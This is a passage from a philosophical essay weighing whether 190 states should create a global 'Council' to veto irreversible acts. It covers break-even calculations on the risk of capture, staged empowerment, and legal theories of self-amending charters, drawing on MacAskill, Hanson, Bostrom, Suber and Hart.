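This reply sensibly changes premise 3. If irreversibility matters because of the options lost, an act that saves a thousand options by closing ten is very different from one that closes a thousand. The founders could accept their own rule and still claim to be a justified exception.

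The exception depends on the Council staying within its mandate. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself bring about the permanent dominance that MacAskill fears. He accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but guesses that they would converge much faster under central bodies with the power to regulate competition. If he is right, a guardian could close off the options it was supposed to protect.

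Counting options is also difficult. The Council closes the option of settling the stars this century and protects the option of choosing carefully in 500 years. The founders have to make a value judgment to say that the second is worth more, and such judgments were meant to come from the reflection. Some of these judgments are fairly safe, since almost everyone would prefer a world where their own side could still win the argument, but others are not. Stocker doubts that people could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". If people can judge some ways of life only by trying them, the Council could preserve those options for centuries while preventing anyone from learning whether they were any good.

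Finally, other people will claim the same exception. A laboratory might say that its uncorrectable AI would keep the peace and so preserve everyone's choices. The founders need a test that they pass and the laboratory fails. Broad consent is plausible, because 190 states have agreed to the Council and nobody outside the laboratory has agreed to the AI. Schliesser observes that conquest produced most of the long-lasting cases of value lock-in that MacAskill describes, which is a good reason to insist on consent. But consent would not make the Council any safer once it existed, because people can agree to something and still be unable to get rid of it later.

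### A founding act that can be undone

The argument would fail at premise 1 if the states could found a guardian and reliably abolish it later. The rule would not forbid such an act, so the founders would not need an exception. This is difficult because the Council has to resist removal by a state that wants to launch probes, yet let humanity abolish it after a change of mind. Later sections discuss whether any design can do both and whether a guardian may veto its own abolition.

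Ord's test covers actions that are *potentially* irreversible, so it still applies to a guardian that is probably removable. If the founders thought there was a 20% chance that nobody would ever manage to remove the Council, they would still need to justify taking that risk.

Abolishing the Council would also not undo its effects. Suppose it lasts 300 years before the member states vote to end it. Some galaxies that people could have reached at the start may by then have moved out of range. Generations will have lived and died without the right to remake their own minds, and the voters will have grown up in a society shaped by the Council's decisions. A delay of 300 years may be a very small loss compared with a future of billions of years, but it is permanent, and the founders should count it even if the Council is easy to remove.

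### Refusing to found a guardian

Doing nothing could also have permanent consequences. If the states refuse to create a Council and a company then launches its probes, nobody can call the probes back. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might be locked in this century, shaping civilisation indefinitely. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's advice that, if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values over narrow and unreflective ones.

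In later work on irreversibility, Sunstein noted that irreversible harms can lie on both sides of a decision, a point that fits this case more closely than his examples about arsenic and coal. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, for example, but a country that scraps its power stations early cannot get back the money it spent on them. In such cases, people cannot decide on the basis of permanence alone. They have to compare how large and how likely each loss would be.

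This is a good answer to anyone who thinks irreversibility alone is enough reason not to create a guardian, but it doesn't show that creating one is right. MacAskill's advice is conditional, and Forethought's paper says only that lock-in might happen this century. A would-be conqueror could also use the same reasoning, arguing that someone is going to lock in the future and it should be a person with good values.

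According to Sachs, Sunstein tried to save part of the precautionary principle by limiting it to catastrophes. Sunstein argued that regulators should guard against the worst cases, provided that this doesn't cost a huge amount or take resources from more pressing problems. Sachs objects that this leaves very little to guard against, because reducing catastrophic risks almost always costs a great deal. The Council illustrates the problem because it is a precaution against catastrophe, and a permanent loss of self-government is about as great a harm as a precaution could cause.

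States that decline to sign the treaty this year can sign it next year, as long as nobody has launched anything in the meantime, but states that sign may never be able to leave. This favours some delay while people are still learning how a guardian would behave and no launch is close. However, states could not easily tell when to stop waiting, because anyone preparing a launch would have good reason to hide it.

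## When would the risk of creating a guardian be worth taking?

The 190 states risk a permanent loss whether or not they create the Council. To choose, they need some idea of how bad and how likely each loss is, and of what they would give up by waiting.

### Is founding a guardian the hardest act to undo?

Human extinction is more certain to last because people could never come back from it, although another civilisation might take their place. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if most other mammals survived, another species would build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. If both chances are taken as a half, there is a 75% chance that some civilisation ends up here. This matters to anyone who mainly wants the universe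 to contain some civilisation, though it doesn't help humans.

Unguarded space settlement would affect a much larger region. If the first arrivals could keep their star systems permanently, the groups with the most power at the time would hold essentially everything. MacAskill points out that an auction would favour the richest instead. Owners could still trade systems or give them away. They could also change their minds about how to live there, so settlement may fix who owns the stars more firmly than it fixes what the owners value.

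A guardian that went wrong would rule one planet, at least at first, and leave most of the stars untouched for any successor. Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so it could not rule forever. But Earth will probably become uninhabitable before then.

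A guardian looks best when we compare the chances of recovery. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on what to value, so many futures would remain possible. He still considers the dictator's rise "clearly" path-dependent, meaning that it changes the odds for the far future even if it does not settle the outcome. Suppose a general's values have a one in a million chance of governing the far future before a coup and a one in three chance afterwards. The general will probably give up control eventually, but the coup has made those values hundreds of thousands of times more likely to prevail.

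A guardian captured by someone seeking total power could be worse than extinction. MacAskill thinks such people are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment.

Founding the Council is less irreversible than causing extinction, since it leaves people alive who may get a chance to correct it. It may also be less irreversible than launching probes, which nobody could overtake. The founders risk permanent misrule, and they can compare that risk with the disasters the Council would prevent.

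### A break-even calculation

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that without a Council there is a 0.1% chance of an irreversible disaster every year. Over 200 years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

A Council that halved the yearly risk would bring this down to

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5%

The Council also brings a new danger, permanent capture. A faction might take it over and keep it, or its own officers might refuse ever to let the reflection end. Let *c* be the chance of this, and assume for now that capture is exactly as bad as the disaster. The world then avoids both with probability (1 − *c*) × 0.905 if the states found the Council, and avoids disaster with probability 0.819 if they do not. The Council pays only if

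*c* < 1 − 0.819/0.905 ≈ 9.5%

9.5% appears twice because the Council removes half of the yearly risk, and the risk of capture that would cancel out this benefit is equal to the risk removed.

Capture would be a much smaller loss than extinction if the Council never gave up power but left people alone nearly all the time, though it might be a greater loss if the Council were cruel. The yearly risk of disaster is also very uncertain. The table shows the highest chance of capture that the states should accept over 200 years if the Council halves that yearly risk. It assumes that once someone has captured the Council, later disasters add nothing to the loss.

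| Permanent capture, compared with the disaster | 0.01% yearly risk without a Council | 0.1% yearly risk | 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 4.1% | 56% | any chance |
| Half as bad | 2.0% | 21% | any chance |
| Equally bad | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Twice as bad | 0.5% | 4.5% | 17% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

"Any chance" means that the states should go ahead even if capture is certain. If the yearly risk is 1%, they face an 87% chance of disaster without a Council, which is worse than certain capture if capture is half as bad as disaster. The acceptable risk of capture ranges from 0.1% to 100% across assumptions that sensible people might hold, so the calculation can't settle whether to create a Council, but it can help identify which assumptions are worth debating.

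Whether the Council is worth creating also depends on when it could be captured. If capture can happen only at the founding, a longer reflection strengthens the case for the Council. Over 1,000 years, with a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster and capture as bad as the disaster, the break-even chance of capture rises from 9.5% to about 39%. If the Council could be captured in any year, the yearly risk of capture has to stay below 0.05%, however long the reflection lasts. A Council that entrenches itself over time probably falls between these two cases.

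There are published estimates for both sides of the comparison, but none fits it well. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) cite Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed that high, it would reach 84% over 1,000 years. One in six per century is about 0.18% a year, and a Council that halved this rate would be worth creating if its risk of capture over two centuries were no more than 17%. Jebari and Adler think a world system of governance would reduce most of the suggested extinction risks, mainly because great powers would stop preparing for war with one another. One example of such preparation is the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. But they admit that the size of the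 reduction is hard to predict, and a Council that could only veto irreversible acts might achieve less than their broader system.

As for capture, Caplan wrote in another post for Econlib (2008) that he saw a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years and then lasting at least 1,000 more. Although this is lower than 9.5%, it averages over all futures, including those in which nobody creates a world authority. If the whole 5% comes from futures with such an authority, the chance of lasting totalitarianism in those futures is 10% if they make up half of all futures, and 25% if they make up a fifth. Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that then turns totalitarian.

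*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the risk as less serious because such a regime could arise only through several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world, for instance by conquest, and then entrench itself. If someone captured the Council, its founders would already have completed much of the first step for them. General estimates of this danger are therefore probably too low for a world with a guardian.

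### Bostrom's case for strong global governance

Bostrom makes the best-known argument that the yearly risk may be high, or may suddenly become so, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If people could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

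Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and they have no reliable way to solve their most serious coordination problems with each other. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

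Different black balls call for different remedies. If anyone can build a doomsday weapon at home, states have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines each person wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behavior and alerts human officers. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. If the danger instead comes from powerful states with strong incentives to act destructively, as when whoever strikes first wins a nuclear war, domestic surveillance is not enough, and the world needs an institution that can forbid the act and inspect every state that might commit it.

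The Council is an institution of this second kind. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is a fair point about homemade weapons, but it has less force against probe launches, because ordinary ambition could lead a state to want a galaxy. The Council could also avoid watching every citizen as long as launches and dangerous AI required large organisations. If a small laboratory could manage either, the Council's inspectors would need surveillance much closer to Bostrom's neck tags.

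Even a well-documented danger is hard to quantify. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Over about 40 years, that would mean a risk of more than 1.7% a year. Other scholars he cites, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability was always very low. Experts disagree this much about a standoff that has already happened, so the founders cannot expect a precise figure for probes.

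Bostrom's argument is also about a milder kind of disaster than the one the Council exists to prevent. He counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Either would be worse than anything in modern history, but humanity could recover. If permanent capture were ten times as bad, the bottom row of the table would apply, and the states could accept only a very small chance of it.

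He concedes that the power he describes would be dangerous in several ways. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently bad ideology or interest group captured it, that could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A world government might also grow sluggish or drift away from the public interest. Surveillance would help despots prevent rebellion, and people who thought they were being recorded might become bland and conventional. This conformity would be especially harmful during a long reflection, which depends on people voicing opinions that most of their neighbours find absurd or offensive.

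Building the machinery and leaving it on standby would not remove the danger, because a later government would only have to switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests designing the system so that it operates only with the permission of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely by preventing a more dangerous project that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. This is plausible, but a faction that wanted the power for itself would make the same argument.

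Bostrom says that a vulnerable world would be one reason for stronger governance, but he does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay, argues that a global government would probably raise existential risk overall, even if some possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Ord also warns that a world with a single point of control could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values.

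### Founding the guardian later

A Council that passes the break-even test today might still be a mistake if the states could found a safer one in 20 years. This example again uses an illustrative yearly disaster risk of 0.1% and treats capture as equally bad. If a Council founded now has an 8% chance of permanent capture, the chance of disaster or capture over 200 years is 16.8% with the Council and 18.1% without it, so founding it now is better than never having one. But if 20 years of study would halve the capture risk to 4%, waiting would lower the total risk to 14.0%, even with the world unguarded for those 20 years. Waiting is worthwhile here as long as it brings the capture risk below about 7.1%.

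If the yearly risk is 1%, the result reverses. A Council founded today with an 8% chance of capture gives the world a 33.8% chance of getting through 200 years safely, compared with 33.2% for a Council founded 20 years later that nobody could ever capture.

Bostrom doubts that the states could wait until a danger became obvious and then act in time. Both superpowers accepted for decades that the threat of nuclear annihilation was real, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiations take time, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. An effective surveillance system would take many years to build, but a newly published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Probe launches would probably give more warning because somebody has to build the probes, although a builder who expected the Council to arrive soon would hurry.

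The states may also lose the chance to found a guardian by agreement. MacAskill expects that if AI drives very rapid technological progress, one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than the rest. It could then impose whatever guardian it liked, or none. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whose work Jebari and Adler review, considers a world state inevitable, perhaps within about 200 years. If he is right, states that refuse to create a world authority only leave its design to someone else. But a forecast that far ahead is a weak reason to sign a treaty this year.

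### Competition or central power

The calculation so far includes only sudden disasters. Under the lock-in paradox there may also be a slow one, in which unchecked competition determines humanity's values. In passages Hanson quotes in his review, MacAskill says a culture can win by conquering others, attracting immigrants, surviving better in new environments or having more children. He sees none of these as evidence that the culture's values are better, and would rather people changed one another's minds through reason, reflection and empathy.

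Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Agriculture, for example, arose through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it. A world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop such pressure.

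Hanson replied that central power would bring convergence sooner, and his *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests why. He thinks past societies may have competed so much because their governments were weak, and that this competition drove cultural evolution. A more capable government lets a society function with less competition, so its culture can drift further in a harmful direction before anything corrects it. He also suspects that many people who want to regulate competition believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

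People disagree partly about what would count as a loss. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a fiercely competitive economy of emulated human minds, a future that some readers find appalling. In the discussion under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he answered that this future contains much that he values, probably more than today's world does. Someone who shares that view will see less need for a Council.

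The break-even figure depends heavily on this dispute. Adding a 0.05% yearly risk that values lock in through slow convergence to the 0.1% yearly risk of sudden disaster gives a total of 0.15% a year. If MacAskill is right and the Council halves both risks, the states can accept a capture risk of up to about 14%. If Hanson is right and the Council halves the risk of disaster but doubles the risk of lock-in, the total stays at 0.15% and the Council isn't worth any risk.

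Some positions fall between these two. Schliesser thinks institutions that prevent empire could sustain cultural diversity without permanent war, and complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to what institutions can do. Ideas might also still compete under a guardian, but in a different way. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, ideas normally spread partly because they help the people who hold them survive and have children. With little war, limits on population and no space settlement, that advantage would shrink. Ideas might then spread mainly because they were persuasive or catchy, but the reflection would succeed only if the ideas that spread were true.

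MacAskill and Hanson both think competition could make values converge eventually, so the most useful evidence would be about speed. Historians could compare regions of similar size, trade and technology, some ruled by one empire and others divided among rival states, and measure how quickly each lost its variety of customs and moral beliefs. Faster losses under empires would support Hanson. Faster losses in the divided regions would support MacAskill if the surviving values were mostly those that helped states win wars.

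It would also help to know how the variety disappeared. *Cultural Evolution*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, develops a theory with separate roles for inheritance from parents, spread between groups and selection of the fittest traits. It derives testable predictions about why some societies are more diverse than others. MacAskill mainly worries about selection. If most of the loss came from groups copying one another, limiting military competition would do little to prevent it, and a world body that brought everyone into the same debates might speed it up.

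Empires are an imperfect guide because they taxed, taught and converted their subjects, and the Council would do none of this. Loose federations that only stopped their members from fighting each other would be a closer match. If the members of such federations stayed as different from one another over several centuries as independent neighbours did, the Council's founders would have some reason to think that a veto alone need not make everyone alike.

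## Can a guardian be built up in stages so that no single step is irreversible?

The 190 states might avoid one all-or-nothing decision by giving the Council a little power at first and adding more only if things went well. MacAskill suggested a similar plan, though without a guardian, in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, a short Forethought essay from October 2025. He presents the plan as a benign counterpart to lock-in escape velocity.

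### A month at a time

In MacAskill's main example, AI progress has begun to accelerate sharply, and the leading country pauses work on the most advanced systems for one month. By the end of the month, its leaders may decide they need longer and add another month, and later perhaps several more.

His second example starts once someone has built a human-level AI that reliably does what its makers intend. The leading country invites every other country to a constitutional convention, and the delegates have one month to settle matters such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AIs should have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. The whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing the thinking themselves instead of relying on AI advisers.

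MacAskill expects short steps to be easier to agree on than a long ban, since one country could pause for a month on its own and still keep its lead. The decisions should also be better informed, because people voting on a second month will have seen the first and can consult more capable AI than anyone has today. Some reflection may also persuade powerful people that they need much more of it.

*Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI strategy, similarly recommends postponing whatever can wait, because later decision-makers will have more and better thinking to draw on. One commenter doubts that this better thinking will always arrive in time, partly because AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. A month's pause at that point would give people powerful engineering tools but little help in deciding how to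 use them.

The goal is viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, which MacAskill compares to high ground where lost travellers can survey the land before choosing a route. In his later essay, he defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify, so people could reach viatopia and still face a large risk of permanent failure.

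A reader of the Forethought newsletter suggested combining the short pause with ways to block the most irreversible decisions, such as launching self-replicating probes. That would add something like a guardian to MacAskill's plan.

### Reflection or slow lock-in?

In a comment on the forum version of the Forethought essay, Jacob Watts objected that a world with conventions of growing length is also a world that locks itself in for a month, then for a year, and so on.

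Arithmetic supports him. Suppose people had to renew the reflection every month, and each vote had a 99.9% chance of passing. The chance of reaching 1,000 years would be about 6 in a million. If the first term lasted a month and each later term were twice as long as the one before, 14 terms would cover more than 1,000 years with only 13 votes to extend. Even if each vote had just a 90% chance of passing, the reflection would have about a 25% chance of lasting that long. A long reflection that starts with short terms therefore needs the terms to lengthen, and in this example the final term alone would run for nearly 700 years.

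Watts also noticed a difference that favours MacAskill. Rulers on the path to permanent power want the same thing throughout, and each term gives them more means to get it. People who are reflecting can change their aims, so there is less reason to expect each period of reflection to be longer than the last. The periods should lengthen only if more reflection is worthwhile and people get better at recognising this.

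This assumes that the better arguments will prevail. In a comment on MacAskill's later essay, the forum writer Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to examine their values well, and that morality is largely a contest for status, which people are reluctant to admit. If he is right, delegates might keep extending the convention because opposing it had become disreputable.

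A more reliable difference is whether people can still refuse to continue the arrangement. If a one-year constitution lapses unless its members renew it, and members who want to leave are about as strong as they were a year ago, they can refuse the tenth renewal as freely as the first. Under lock-in escape velocity, the rulers stay unless someone removes them, and their opponents grow weaker with each extension. MacAskill's pause meets this standard only partly, because the country with the most power also decides whether to extend the pause.

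A pause could become hard to end even if nobody wanted power. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill opposes stopping new AI training now, although he favours a pause once AI can do AI research. If training stopped today, slower companies would catch up with the leaders, and everyone could keep stockpiling chips. If one company then broke the pause, progress could be much faster than before. The same build-up could happen during a later pause. Lifting that pause after ten years might be far more dangerous than lifting it after a month, so officials could in good faith recommend another extension and stricter policing.

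OscarD, another commenter on the forum version, agreed with MacAskill but expected allies to be hard to find. People who want AI to advance quickly may see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, and advertising the possibility of extensions would confirm their suspicion. He did not think supporters should hide that possibility.

That worry has a good precedent. The US Department of State's *Freedom From War* (1961) proposed disarming the world in stages. It announced at the outset that in the last stage no state would have the military power to challenge a United Nations Peace Force. The John Birch Society wanted the United States to leave the United Nations, and its magazine, *American Opinion*, reprinted the plan and sold it at seven copies for a dollar.

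The Council's founders would have the same problem. If they announced every stage, their opponents would fight the first as hard as the last. If they kept the later stages secret, nobody could claim that states which joined a harmless register had agreed to an armed Council. A separate treaty for each stage would make consent more genuine, provided a state could stop after any stage.

### The Council in five stages

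Suppose the states begin with a Council that only publishes planned acts, and give it more power through a new treaty every five years. Before each treaty, they ask who could still remove the Council, how hard that would be, and whether anyone would notice that the last chance to do so was passing.

| Stage | What the Council does | Who could still remove it | Cost of removing it | Would they notice the last chance passing? |
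|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes planned irreversible acts | Any few large states, by no longer reporting | An office closes | The last chance is still far off |
| 2 | Delays each act by 90 days | Any few large states, by ignoring the delay | Rivals stop waiting too | Yes, if nobody can renew the delay |
| 3 | Inspects laboratories, launch sites and data centres | A group of large states, by expelling inspectors | Suspicion, perhaps a race to launch | Only partly, because reliance on inspectors grows slowly |
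| 4 | Blocks acts through its member states | A coalition of strong states, by refusing to enforce | Sanctions, or war with other members | Probably, if they keep their own forces |
| 5 | Blocks acts with its own forces or AI | Its staff, or nobody if machines do the enforcing | Mutiny or war | Probably not |

Publishing plans is mostly harmless. But to compile the register, the states first have to agree on which acts count as irreversible, and the Council would probably carry that definition into every later stage. The register could also start a race, because a company that reads that a rival plans to launch in March may decide to launch in February.

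A 90-day delay matters little to a probe builder, since even a probe travelling near the speed of light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. The delay gives governments time to object and rivals time to negotiate. But if the Council can restart the clock whenever a builder changes the plans, 41 delays in a row would hold up a launch for ten years, giving the Council a veto that no state had voted for. Limiting each project to one delay would prevent this, although builders might then hide changes until the 90 days were over.

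Inspection is harder to give up. A government that wants to abolish the Council has to know whether its rivals are preparing launches, and after a few years the Council's inspectors may be the only people who can tell it. Expelling the inspectors also looks like preparation for a launch. The states could limit this dependence by keeping their own satellites and intelligence services and by insisting on seeing the inspectors' original findings. That would be expensive, and a finance minister could reasonably object to paying for the same information twice.

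Once the Council can order member states to stop a launch, it has real power, but the members still control the police and soldiers. Some people would prefer to start near this stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development until it could go ahead without catastrophic risk, while keeping access to current, safe applications. Anyone who thinks disaster is close will not want to spend five years on a register first. With an illustrative 0.1% yearly risk of disaster, 15 years of registers, delays and inspections would mean a 1.5% chance of disaster before the Council could block anything. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance would be 14%.

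A Council that acts through its members cannot stop a launch by a country that the others are afraid to fight. This weakness also keeps the Council removable, because it depends on the cooperation of the states it might one day have to restrain.

### Crossing the line without noticing

Giving the Council its own forces would fix that weakness, but it would also enable the Council to resist abolition. The states could divide this step too, perhaps by paying for a few more ships or drones each year. There would still be a point after which they could not reverse the process, but it would be much harder to see.

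Suppose the Council starts with 10 units of military strength and its members have 90 between them. The Council's forces grow by 5% a year, and the members, feeling safer, cut theirs by 5% a year. The two sides are equal after about 22 years. But if only a third of the members' strength would ever join an effort to remove the Council, the Council matches its opponents after about 11 years. An official who watched only the totals might still think there was plenty of time to change course. No single year's budget looks decisive, and the members can't know in advance who would join.

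AI could shorten this process from decades to months. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could "organically" become a world government if it led quickly to superintelligence. The project's governing board would control the AI by default, and the project might disarm every other military power without bloodshed. If the Council ran the project, the Council could move from inspecting laboratories to the final stage without a treaty granting it forces. MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer an explicitly temporary arrangement, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. That promise helps only if the members are still strong enough then to enforce it.

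Other safeguards would reduce the risk that one faction takes over. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests using several suppliers of military AI, since a single person could in principle control all of an automated army. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argues that if several countries write an AI's constitution together, each has an interest in forbidding the AI to help anyone overthrow one of their governments. He thinks even five countries would be unlikely to all become authoritarian. These are sensible protections against a coup, but they would do little if the machines kept enforcing a treaty that every member had come to regret.

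The states could also decide never to give the Council forces of its own. Whether that is wise depends on how dangerous the world is. Suppose the Council in the earlier example, which halves the yearly risk of disaster but has an 8% chance of permanent capture, is armed. Suppose also that a weaker Council, which depends on its members for forces, cuts the yearly risk by only a quarter but has a 1% chance of capture. If the yearly risk without a Council is 0.1%, the total chance of disaster or capture over 200 years is 16.8% with the armed Council, as before, and 14.8% with the weaker one. If the yearly risk is 1%, the armed Council is better, with a total of 66% compared with 78%. These numbers are invented, but they show that stopping early could be a good final choice if disasters are fairly unlikely.

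### What the states could learn first

Going in stages mainly helps by letting the states watch the Council at work before they arm it. Suppose again that an armed Council would have an 8% chance of permanent capture. During the earlier stages, the states look for warning signs, such as inspectors who favour one country or officers who conceal their mistakes. Suppose they would see such signs in 60% of the Councils that were going to end in capture, and in 10% of the others. If they refuse to arm any Council that shows these signs, the chance of capture among those they arm falls from 8% to about 3.7%.

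That improvement depends on bad Councils behaving badly while people can still remove them. A faction that planned to seize the Council would have a strong reason to behave well until it had an army. If warning signs were as rare in bad Councils as in good ones, the chance of capture would remain 8%, however long the states watched.

A clean record is also weak evidence if the Council makes few important decisions. A Council with a 1 in 20 chance of abusing its power in each decision would still have about a 21% chance of making 30 decisions without an abuse. Nor can the states learn from an unarmed Council how an armed one would treat people who wanted to abolish it. They would probably learn a good deal about the Council's competence and honesty, but much less about whether it would give up power.

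### Making the last step visible

When 190 states sign one treaty to create a powerful Council, everyone can see that the decision is momentous. Newspapers report it, opponents organise, and parliaments can refuse to ratify the treaty. If the Council gains the same power through 25 years of renewals and budget increases, people might never ask whether the world should have an authority it cannot remove, because each new measure will look small beside what the states have already accepted.

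MacAskill saw a similar problem in the gradual acceleration of AI. *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, announce when an intelligence explosion has begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month after the announcement and host a convention. MacAskill told Wiblin that this artificial line would turn a gradual process into a binary one, which would give governments a definite moment to act.

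The Council's members could draw a line in the same way. They might agree that the Council may not own weapons, command an automated force or run an AGI project unless a special vote approves it, and they could ask independent experts to report each year on whether the members could still remove the Council. The experts would need to count only the states that would really take part in removing it, since the total strength of all the members could be misleading for a decade or more.

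American states provide a modest example of forcing a question onto the agenda. Bowie (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Constitutional Convention*, explains that fourteen state constitutions require voters to consider, every few decades, whether to hold a constitutional convention. When Rhode Island asked its voters in 2024, 62% voted against one. The result changed nothing, but the voters knew they had a choice and what it was. A "no" in Rhode Island keeps the existing government in place, but the Council should be set up so that a "no", or a failure to vote, leaves it without forces.

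The vote to arm the Council would still be irreversible, or close to it, so building the guardian in stages only postpones the irreversible step. The delay helps if the states use it to learn and are still strong enough to refuse. But if inspectors found a fleet of probes almost ready to launch from a country that nobody dared to fight, the frightened members could be asked to arm the Council within days, after watching it work for only a few years.

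## Can a guardian be made revocable, and who could revoke it?

Suppose the frightened members arm the Council under a charter that lets two-thirds of the 190 states abolish it at any time. The Council would then be subject to *revocation*, meaning that someone other than the guardian could end its power. The founders could tell their critics that founding the Council was reversible after all, provided that a vote to abolish it was legally valid and the states could enforce the result.

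The Council's lawyers might well dispute the vote to abolish it. They could argue that if the Council may block irreversible acts, it may also block a vote that would allow them. Abolition would not itself launch any probes, and the states could found another Council a year later, but a company with probes on the launch pad could launch them the morning after the vote.

### A clause that amends itself

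An abolition clause is part of the charter it abolishes, and the Danish jurist Alf Ross saw a contradiction in this kind of change. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, explains Ross's argument using a constitution that amends its own rules for amendment. Suppose that under Article 20 of the Council's charter, at least 127 states must approve any amendment, and the states want to raise the number to 150. According to Ross, the change has to follow from a deduction:

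1. An amendment is valid if and only if at least 127 states approve it.
2. At least 127 states have approved a new Article 20, which replaces 127 with 150.
3. Therefore the new Article 20 is law, and an amendment is valid if and only if at least 150 states approve it.

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other because they give different results for a proposal with 130 votes. A conclusion validly deduced from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them, so Ross thought Article 20 could not amend itself. Abolishing the Council would raise the same problem, because the conclusion would be that Article 20 no longer had any force.

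The two versions of Article 20 are never in force at the same time, but Ross would answer that the new version gets its authority only from the old one, so the old one must still appear as a premise. To explain how constitutions change anyway, he supposed that an unwritten, unchangeable rule stands above them. Under this rule, people obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on forever. The member states could therefore hand their amending power to a different majority. But the rule makes no provision for ending the charter without naming a successor, so it would not help anyone who wanted to abolish the Council.

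In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber calls this unwritten rule "comical and unscientific", because the only reason to believe in it is that Ross's logic requires it. He agrees with Ross that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. By his count, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and nobody had challenged these changes in court as a contradiction. Suber (1990) adds in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* that if every law needed an earlier law to authorise it, no legal system could have started. A court would very probably let the states use Article 20 to amend itself, and would have little reason to treat abolition differently.

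### Two kinds of unlimited power

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asks whether a parliament with unlimited power can limit itself. A parliament with *continuing* power can pass any law at any time except one that binds its successors. A parliament with *self-embracing* power can also give up some of that power for good, but only once. Hart compares the first to a God who can never become less than all-powerful, and the second to a God who can destroy his own omnipotence. Neither kind of power is logically required. British courts treat Parliament's power as continuing, but Hart thinks this is simply the arrangement that people came to accept.

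The Council is revocable only if the member states have continuing power over its charter, meaning power they cannot give up. A promise in the charter never to abolish the Council would then be void, however many states had signed it. If their power were self-embracing, they could give it up, so one frightened assembly could make the Council permanent and leave later assemblies with no legal remedy.

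The Council itself needs the legal power to resign, but it might then try to leave its forces to a successor that no state had approved. The constitutional lawyer A.V. Dicey held that Parliament could end its own existence by statute. Hart asks whether, if so, it could also transfer all its powers to another body, such as the Manchester Corporation. The founders should therefore let the Council resign but not choose its successor.

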